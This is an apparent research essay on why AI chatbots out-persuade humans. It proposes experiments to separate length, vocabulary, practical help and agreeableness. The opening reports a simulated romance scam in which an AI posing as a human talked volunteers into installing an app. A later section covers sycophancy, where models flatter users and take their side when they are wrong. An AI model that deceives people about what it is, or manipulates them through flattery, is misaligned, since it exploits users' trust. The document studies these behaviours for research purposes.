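The best evidence that agreeableness persuades comes from an experiment in which the persuader had no argument to make. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports a simulation of a romance-baiting scam, in which a fraudster befriends someone over weeks or months before suggesting a fake investment. The researchers asked 22 volunteers to text two partners, a person and an AI posing as one, for at least 15 minutes each per day over seven days. On the last day, each partner tried to get the volunteer to install a harmless app.

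The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers to install its app, compared with 18% for the human partners. Volunteers also felt more emotional trust in the AI and a stronger connection to it. The AI's lead was less certain on reliability and on a scale designed to measure trust in online communication. One volunteer described the AI as a very good listener who "made me feel heard and understood".

Long messages and fast replies can't easily explain this result, because the AI was told to write 10 to 30 words at a time and software delayed its replies by several minutes. There was also no policy to discuss, so a list of facts would have been little use. Emotional attention is therefore a more plausible explanation here than in the contests with debaters.

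The AI's manner isn't the only possible explanation for the trust it gained. Volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI rather than the human, and the AI restarted conversations that had gone quiet, so the amount of contact may have mattered as much as its manner. The AI also recommended a productivity app, while the human recommended a puzzle app, and some people may just have preferred the productivity app.

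The sample is also very small, as the percentages correspond to 10 and 4 of 22 volunteers. If the four who installed the human's app were all among the ten who installed the AI's, six people installed only the AI's app and nobody installed only the human's, and an exact test gives a *P* value of 0.03. If the two groups didn't overlap, the split is ten to four and the *P* value is 0.18.

The human partners whom Prada calls scammers in *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (2026) were people from a university with six hours of training. Professional criminals might have done better. The experiment also measured compliance with a small request, which doesn't require anyone to give up an opinion. A volunteer with no view on productivity apps can install one as a favour to a friend, but few people would change their mind about immigration to please one.

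### Why validation can go with less persuasion

In the UBC experiment, conversations with a larger share of validation tended to show smaller changes, although the estimate was uncertain. Validation may put people off. The causation may also be reversed, because people who resist persuasion raise objections that a polite persuader then acknowledges. Phrases like "I understand your concern" would then appear most often in conversations that are going badly.

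Validation can look harmful even when it helps, if reluctant people raise more objections and so receive more of it. Suppose that each validating sentence raises a person's rating by 0.2 points, and that the persuader writes one after each objection. An open-minded person raises one objection and would have moved 2 points without validation, so they move 2.2. A reluctant person raises four objections and wouldn't otherwise have moved, so they move 0.8. An analyst who sees only the totals would find that three extra validating sentences were associated with 1.4 points less persuasion, a loss of about 0.47 points per sentence, when the true effect is a gain of 0.2.

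The simulated conversations offer some indirect support. Poungpeth and colleagues found that models gave more encouragement and affirmation when users vented their feelings, and more compliments when users told personal stories. But the mixture of techniques was otherwise similar across 15 styles of user message, which included arguing and correcting the model. The researchers did not measure persuasion. They also used a language model to play the users, and real people may object in ways that draw out more reassurance.

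A count of validation also includes moments when the persuader gives up, such as telling a reluctant person "you're right, it isn't for you". These surrenders alone could produce a negative correlation with persuasion, even if acknowledging a concern helps. Pleasantness correlated positively with persuasion in the same experiment, but this could overstate its effect. People who have just found a solution to their problem may rate the conversation as more pleasant for that reason.

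### How training makes models agreeable

Sycophancy comes partly from the same training on human preferences that encourages long answers. Dönmez and Falenska cite an analysis by Sharma and colleagues in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched their own views. Raters sometimes chose a sycophantic answer over a correct one, and reward models trained on their choices sometimes scored the sycophantic answer higher.

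Training can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a chatbot's strong habit of agreeing. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two equally good answers 55% of the time. A standard reward model learns to score that answer higher by the log odds of that choice, ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20. This difference is small but always favours agreement, so a chatbot that learns to maximise its score will tend to agree far more than 55% of the time, unless something else in its training prevents this.

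Chatbots' flattery can be obvious to users. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* quotes OpenAI acknowledging that some versions of GPT-4o were "overly flattering or agreeable". Cheng and colleagues found that, across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models took the user's side in 51% of disputes where a Reddit community had judged the user to be in the wrong.

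Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the models behind the leading chatbots in September 2026. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. This sycophancy doesn't seem to be getting worse. The share of supporting considerations showed no significant trend after 2024, with an estimated change of −0.24 percentage points a year.

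User preferences may be one reason sycophancy has levelled off. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred an agreeing AI, but they compared it with one that disapproved of what the user had done. People may prefer agreement to disapproval and still dislike more agreement than they are used to.

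Experience may also weaken the influence of a chatbot's agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people who expect a chatbot to take their side make allowances for this and pay attention to the remaining information. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings after talking to a chatbot than less frequent users did.

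## How to test each explanation separately

Much of the evidence for the four explanations comes from counting features in finished conversations and checking which ones correlate with persuasion. Even careful counting can't show which features persuade, because the features tend to occur together and persuadees influence what persuaders write. A larger sample would make the correlations more precise but wouldn't remove either problem.

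### What mediation analysis assumes

Mediation analysis turns these correlations into causal estimates, but only under a strong assumption, which Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, call sequential ignorability. Let *T* be the kind of persuader (1 for an AI, 0 for a human). *M*(*t*) is the number of claims that a persuadee would receive from persuader *t*, and *Y*(*t*, *m*) is the persuadee's final agreement if they talked to persuader *t* and received *m* claims. *X* stands for everything the researchers measured before the conversation, such as the persuadee's starting opinion. For every *t*, *t*′, *m* and *X*, two statements must be true:

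- {*Y*(*t*′, *m*), *M*(*t*)} ⊥ *T* | *X*
- *Y*(*t*′, *m*) ⊥ *M*(*t*) | *T* = *t*, *X*

The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the bar means "among people with the same". The first statement is that the kind of persuader people get is unrelated to how they would respond, which random assignment guarantees. The second is that, among people with the same *X* and the same kind of persuader, the number of claims they receive is unrelated to how they would respond to any given number. This means that no unmeasured cause affects both the number of claims and the outcome.

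Every number of claims must also be possible for both AI and human persuaders. This condition nearly fails when an AI makes about 37 claims per conversation and human debaters make about 3.

Randomly assigning the persuader doesn't ensure that the second statement holds, since curious people may both draw out more claims and change their minds more easily. Measuring curiosity before the conversation and including it in *X* would help. But if something the persuader writes makes someone curious halfway through, the usual analysis can't adjust for that, even if the researchers measure curiosity after every turn, because *X* can contain only what came before the conversation.

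The data can't show whether the second statement is true, and *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) points out that no experiment can make it true, even with randomization. Researchers can only ask how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to overturn their result. Imai and colleagues measure that strength as ρ, the correlation between the parts of the feature and the outcome that the analysis leaves unexplained. In the simplest version, the indirect effect falls to zero when ρ equals the correlation between feature and outcome among people with the same kind of persuader.

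For example, when Liu and colleagues analysed maximizers on their own, each additional maximizer per 100 words was associated with 10.4 points more compliance, with a standard error of 2.6. In a sample of 697, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15. A hidden cause that produced even this weak correlation, such as differences in how agreeable quiz takers are, could account for the whole path through maximizers. Researchers have to use judgement to set ρ, and they are still looking for better ways to choose plausible values, as in *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation* (2026).

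### Removing features one at a time

The alternative is to change one feature at a time and assign people to the versions at random. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) did this with conversations about conspiracy theories. In the first experiment, 1,290 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, rated their belief from 0 to 100 and then discussed it with GPT-4. Most got a version with one feature altered. The table shows the versions that changed what the AI wrote.

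| Version | Instruction to the AI | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Counter the belief with reasons and evidence | 10.9 |
| Just the facts | Inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| Concise | Be as short as possible while still persuasive | 13.8 |
| No facts | Persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts was clearly less effective than the original. But the instructions also changed features they didn't mention. The concise version cut the number of words per conversation from 1,226 to 588, but it also reduced the number of claims by about a third and attempts to build rapport by 1.1 standard deviations. The version without facts used many more stories and analogies and more appeals to empathy. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that this prompt removed several features together, not just facts.

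The experiment could also reliably detect only large differences. It had an 80% chance of producing a significant result if a version differed from the original by 6 to 7 points, which is more than the AI's entire lead over champion debaters in the 2026 contests.

Costello and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, which shows how far such analyses can differ from experimental results. They had GPT-4o rate the AI's first message in each conversation for five groups of persuasive strategies. They estimated that the changes in strategy between the original and the version without facts should have reduced persuasion by about 16 points, but the measured reduction was only about 7. Both figures could be right only if banning facts had separately increased persuasion by about 9 points. More likely, the analysis overestimated how much the strategies mattered.

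### A switch for each feature

In a factorial experiment, software randomly chooses between two settings for each feature in every conversation, independently of the other features. For example, one persuadee might receive long replies in plain words, with practical details but no validation. For each of the four explanations, the table lists the feature to change, what has to stay the same and how to check that it did.

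| Explanation | What changes | What stays the same | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Short or long replies, sent after 5 or 90 seconds | The claims and their order | Count words and claims, record reply times |
| Vocabulary | Plain or elaborate words | Claims, length and certainty | Measure big words and hedges, have readers compare meanings |
| Practical help | Practical details or other facts | Number of checkable claims, length | Have coders sort the claims |
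| Agreeableness | A validating sentence or a neutral one | Claims, length and the persuader's position | Have coders judge whether the persuader gave way |

Volume is the hardest explanation to test because it combines claims, words and speed. The 2026 limit on the AI's throughput changed all three at once. If persuasion depends only on the claims, length and speed should make no difference when the claims are the same. If people treat length as a sign of a strong case, longer replies should persuade more. If speed works by leaving people no time to object, fast replies should persuade more and draw fewer objections. A further test could vary the number of claims while keeping the length fixed.

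The vocabulary test has to hold expressed certainty constant, because Liu and colleagues' result concerned words like "totally", not long words in general. Confident wording therefore needs to be varied separately.

To test the effect of practical detail, the researchers need to replace other facts with practical details, because simply adding details would also increase the number of claims. The persuader should also give the details at a fixed point, whether or not the persuadee asks, so that people who are already half convinced don't get more practical help than anyone else.

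The same applies to validation, so the coin toss would decide whether an objection gets a validating reply or a neutral one.

Suppose the person being persuaded worries that an electric car will run out of charge. The table gives five versions of an invented reply. Each makes three checkable claims, and all but the longer version have 34 words.

| Version | Reply |
|---|---|
| Basic | Here are three points to think about. Most new electric cars go over 200 miles on a charge. Most drivers cover under 40 miles a day. Electric cars have no engine oil to change. |
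| Longer | Here are three points to think about. Start with how far the car can go. Most new electric cars go over 200 miles on a charge. Then think about how far you need to go. Most drivers cover under 40 miles a day. There is one more thing to bear in mind. Electric cars have no engine oil to change. |
| Elaborate | The following three considerations warrant your attention. The majority of contemporary electric vehicles exceed 200 miles per charge. Most motorists' journeys total under 40 miles daily. Electric vehicles require no periodic engine oil replacement. |
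| Practical | Here are three points to think about. Most new electric cars go over 200 miles on a charge. Most drivers cover under 40 miles a day. Most dealers will offer you a test drive. |
| Validating | I can see why that worries you. Most new electric cars go over 200 miles on a charge. Most drivers cover under 40 miles a day. Electric cars have no engine oil to change. |

Big words make up 44% of the elaborate version and 9% of the basic one. The longer version has 60 words but adds no facts. The validating version sympathises with the worry without agreeing that it is a reason to avoid the car. All combinations of the four changes give 16 replies, and the speed switch needs no new text.

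Even here, the elaborate version makes a slightly different claim from the basic one, because a "contemporary" vehicle could be several years old. Writers easily miss such slips, so someone else should check the versions.

Fixed replies are easiest to control. They don't allow a real conversation, but they may keep most of its persuasive effect. In Costello and colleagues' second experiment, a single message written for the individual had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full dialogue, with an uncertainty range of 58% to 101%. Single messages are therefore a reasonable way to test vocabulary or practical details, but they can't test whether speed and volume stop people from arguing back, because the recipient can't reply.

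### Why a prompt for one feature changes others

Researchers could ask a model to use longer words or be more supportive, but other features of its writing would probably change too. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2024) explains that models learn which words and ideas go together in ordinary writing, so an instruction to change one idea can also change related ones. Formal vocabulary often appears in long, cautious, impersonal texts, so a request for formal words may also make the writing longer, more cautious and more impersonal.

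Careful prompting reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Marusich and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain its predictions in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations had similar average lengths and reading levels, but the extremely persuasive ones also contained exaggerated and manipulative language.

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) went further by keeping the content constant. Its 407 British participants read experts' advice about the budget for an imaginary flood barrier, then questioned an AI assistant that argued against the experts. The assistant used the same pre-written arguments with everyone and structured each answer as one sentence, three bullet points and a closing sentence. The researchers independently varied whether it was warm, with praise and emojis, and whether it related its explanations to the participant's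 job, studies or hobbies. Participants noticed both differences. But the personal references added about 21 words per answer, and both changes made the text easier to read, so the experiment couldn't fully separate their effects from those of length and readability.

It is safer for researchers to choose the claims first, then have a person or model rewrite one draft into each version. Readers who don't know what the experiment is testing then list the claims in each message and rate its warmth, certainty and difficulty. If they rate an elaborate version as colder than the plain one, the researchers rewrite it before any persuadee sees it. In live conversations, one model could draft each reply and another could edit it into the assigned version.

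The editing model also needs checking. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of models rewriting arguments, warns that the models' preference for positive language could even turn an argument against something into one in favour of it. *BiasReducer* (2026) is a useful starting point because it measures features such as length, confidence, hedging and sycophancy, and provides controlled rewrites that increase or decrease most of them. It uses these measures and rewrites to correct reward models, so researchers would have to test them again on human readers.

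Rewriting a message twice can remove some of the remaining differences. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, noticed that a model asked to change the sentiment of a text also tends to correct its typing errors, so comparing the rewrite with the original would measure the effects of both changes together. They therefore ask the model to change the sentiment back, and then they compare the two rewrites, which both have correct spelling. In a persuasion experiment, the model would make a plain message elaborate and then make the elaborate version plain again. Persuadees would see one of these two rewrites, never the original.

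The method works if the unwanted changes are the same in both directions and their effects simply add to the feature's effect. Correcting typing errors probably meets the first condition. Changes in length may not, because a model could lengthen a message when making it elaborate and shorten it when making it plain. Reber and colleagues developed the method for reward models, not people.

Statistical methods can adjust for differences that remain. Imai and Nakamura have an open model write or copy out each text, then record the model's internal representation of it, which is a long list of numbers. A second neural network condenses this list into a shorter summary of the features that might affect readers, apart from the one under study. They then compare texts with similar summaries. In their main example, the feature under study is whether a politician's biography mentions military service,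 and the summary has to capture differences in education, family and the biography's length.

The method requires that the feature can change without changing the rest of the text, a condition called separability. Vocabulary probably meets this condition, but length and the number of claims are harder to separate because only so many claims fit into 50 words. The summary also must not reveal whether a text has the feature, because then there would be no similar texts with and without it to compare.

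In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) find features inside a model, strengthen or weaken them while it writes, and then correct for other differences between the texts in the analysis. They show that comparing the texts without this correction gives badly biased results.

Readers may also disagree about whether a feature is present. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) assumes that readers perceive a feature the way researchers label it. This is reasonable when specific words define the feature, as with maximizers, but less safe for validation, since "I can see why that worries you" may comfort one person and seem patronising to another. Asking the people being persuaded how understood they felt would show whether the change in validation worked.

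### How many people the experiment needs

The required sample depends on the smallest effect worth finding and on how much people's answers vary. Suppose final agreement has a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for starting opinion and issue. Call this residual spread σ, and call the smallest effect of interest δ. With half the sample in each version, the total needed is

*N* = (2 × σ × (1.96 + 0.84) / δ)²

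The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from requiring 80% power. For a 2-point effect, *N* = (2 × 20 × 2.8 / 2)² = 56², or about 3,100 people.

The same 3,100 people are enough to test four features. Each feature has two settings, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions, with about 196 people per version. To estimate the effect of length, researchers compare everyone who received long replies with everyone who received short ones, about 1,570 people in each group. Vocabulary, practical details and validation vary independently of length, so they balance out across the two groups. The researchers then regroup the same people to estimate the effect of each other feature. Changing one feature at a time would require an unaltered group and four altered ones, each with about 1,570 people, for a total of about 7,800.

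A spread of 20 points may be slightly too low. The confidence interval for the difference between single messages and dialogues in Costello and colleagues' second experiment implies about 22 points, and the standard errors in Yazan and colleagues' study imply about 24. At 24 points, the experiment would need about 4,500 people. If a switch changes the feature by only half as much as intended, and its effect halves as a result, the experiment needs four times as many people.

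Features may also work differently in combination. For example, validation might help only when practical advice follows it. To test this, researchers subtract the effect of validation without practical advice from its effect with practical advice. This difference, called an interaction, involves four groups instead of two, which doubles its standard error. Detecting a 2-point interaction therefore takes four times the sample, or about 12,500 people.

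Leaving out interactions can be misleading. In the flood-barrier experiment, warmth alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive, and so did personal references alone. Together they lowered persuasiveness by much less than the sum of these effects, because the interaction added about 11 points. Averaged over conditions with and without the other feature, each feature lowered persuasiveness by only about 1.5 points, so someone who saw only the averages would conclude that neither mattered much.

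Small factorial experiments can also miss real differences. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) assigned 200 people to four groups of 50. Two groups chatted on Telegram, one with a person and the other with a GPT-4 bot. The other two read paragraphs, one group's written by a person and the other's by GPT-4. Participants changed 18% to 24% of their answers, depending on the group, and the differences were not significant. With 100 people on each side of a comparison, the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 0.4 standard deviations or larger, or 8 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 20. A second model also shortened the bot's chat messages and matched them to the participant's style, which reduced differences in length and vocabulary that might have given the bot an advantage.

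### From a persuasive feature to an explanation of the gap

A feature explains part of models' persuasive lead over humans only if it persuades people and is more common in what models write. Suppose each validating sentence adds half a point of agreement, and models and humans both write four per conversation. Validation then adds 2 points for both, so it contributes nothing to the models' lead.

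Testing this takes two more steps. One is to reduce the model's use of the feature to the level found in human conversations and see how much its lead shrinks. The other is to have human persuaders use more of the feature and see how much they catch up. If humans make two practical suggestions per conversation and the model makes seven, the model should be reduced to two, because cutting it to none would remove more than the difference that needs explaining.

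These two tests can give different answers, as in this invented example, where each cell gives a persuasive effect in points.

| | Feature at human level | Feature at AI level |
|---|---|---|
| Human persuader | 8 | 10 |
| AI persuader | 10 | 14 |

In ordinary conversations, the AI leads by 14 − 8 = 6 points. Taking the feature away from the AI reduces its lead to 10 − 8 = 2 points, which suggests that the feature explains two thirds of the lead. Giving the feature to the humans reduces the lead to 14 − 10 = 4 points, which suggests that it explains one third. The two estimates differ because the feature adds 4 points for the AI but only 2 for humans. For the same reason, Imai and colleagues define two indirect effects, one for each kind of persuader.

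The shares of the AI's lead that different features explain don't have to add up to 100%. If the AI needs replies that are both long and fast to stay ahead, removing either feature could erase its whole lead, and each would then seem to explain all of it.

The throughput limit and the coaching in the 2026 contests were versions of these two tests. The coaching was a weak test because the debaters still had to type every claim. A stronger test would let human persuaders paste in prepared claims in a random half of their conversations. Costello and colleagues suggest that humans might counter conspiracy beliefs about as effectively as AI if they had comparable evidence. Similar tests could use software to reword a human's draft or suggest a practical first step.

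A human who gets such help may still not be a fair comparison for the model. Imai and colleagues' definitions assume that only the amount of the feature matters, not how it was produced. But a canvasser who pastes in 20 claims about pensions may be unable to answer questions about them, while a model that produced the same claims could probably explain them.

Testing human persuaders is also expensive. At the £140 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid professional canvassers, a typical 14-minute conversation costs about £33, so 1,570 conversations would cost about £51,000 in wages. Researchers could therefore use models to find which features persuade, then test only the most promising ones with human persuaders.

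### Identity, tailoring, actions and time

Changing how a persuader writes can also change who people think they are talking to, as the throughput limit seems to have done in the 2026 contests. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't ask persuadees what they thought their partner was, because most took part several times and the question could have influenced their later conversations. Havin and Kleinman told everyone whether their partner was a bot or a person, so their comparison of the two combines the effect of the text with the effect of the label.

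An experiment could separate the two explanations by randomly labelling the partner as human or AI, regardless of what it was. If long replies persuade equally well under both labels, they don't work mainly by revealing a machine. This design deceives some participants, so researchers would have to tell them the truth afterwards. If each person has only one conversation, asking at the end who they thought they were talking to has little downside.

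Fixed messages are easy to compare, but they lose whatever a model gains by tailoring its argument to the individual. Researchers could instead have every version of a message answer the reader's own stated reason, with the same claims in each version. To test tailoring itself, they could give some people a message written for someone who holds the same opinion for different reasons. The two groups would then read messages that are, on average, equally long and equally factual, and only the fit between message and reader would differ.

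Trust in AI may also affect the results. Across three experiments on conspiracy beliefs, each additional point of trust on a seven-point scale was associated with about 2.1 points more persuasion. Researchers should therefore measure trust before the conversation, so that the persuader can't have influenced it.

The experiment should also record what people do. After their petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues warned that findings about attitudes may be a poor guide to behaviour. In the flood-barrier experiment, the assistant's manner affected people's confidence in the experts but had no detectable effect on their budget decisions. Measuring behaviour is especially important when testing practical help, since its main benefit may be to get people to act on a view they already hold.

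Measuring actions requires larger samples, though. When about half of people take a yes-or-no action, its standard deviation is 50 percentage points. The 3,100 people needed to detect a 2-point change in attitude are then enough to detect only a 5-point change in the share of people who act. Detecting a 2-point change in that share would take about 19,600 people.

Measuring each feature's effect months later is even harder. If a 2-point effect shrinks to 15% of its original size, as the AI's overall effect did in the 2026 contests, only 0.3 points remain. Detecting that would take about 140,000 people. It would be more practical to follow up after a week or two, or to compare only the most and least persuasive combinations of features months later.

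Researchers also have to track who drops out. In Costello and colleagues' second experiment, 5.1% of people left during the full dialogue, compared with 0.8% of those who read a single message. If long replies bore reluctant people into leaving, long replies will look more persuasive than they are, because the people who remain are easier to persuade. Researchers can cautiously correct for this, as Costello and colleagues did, by counting everyone who leaves as unpersuaded.
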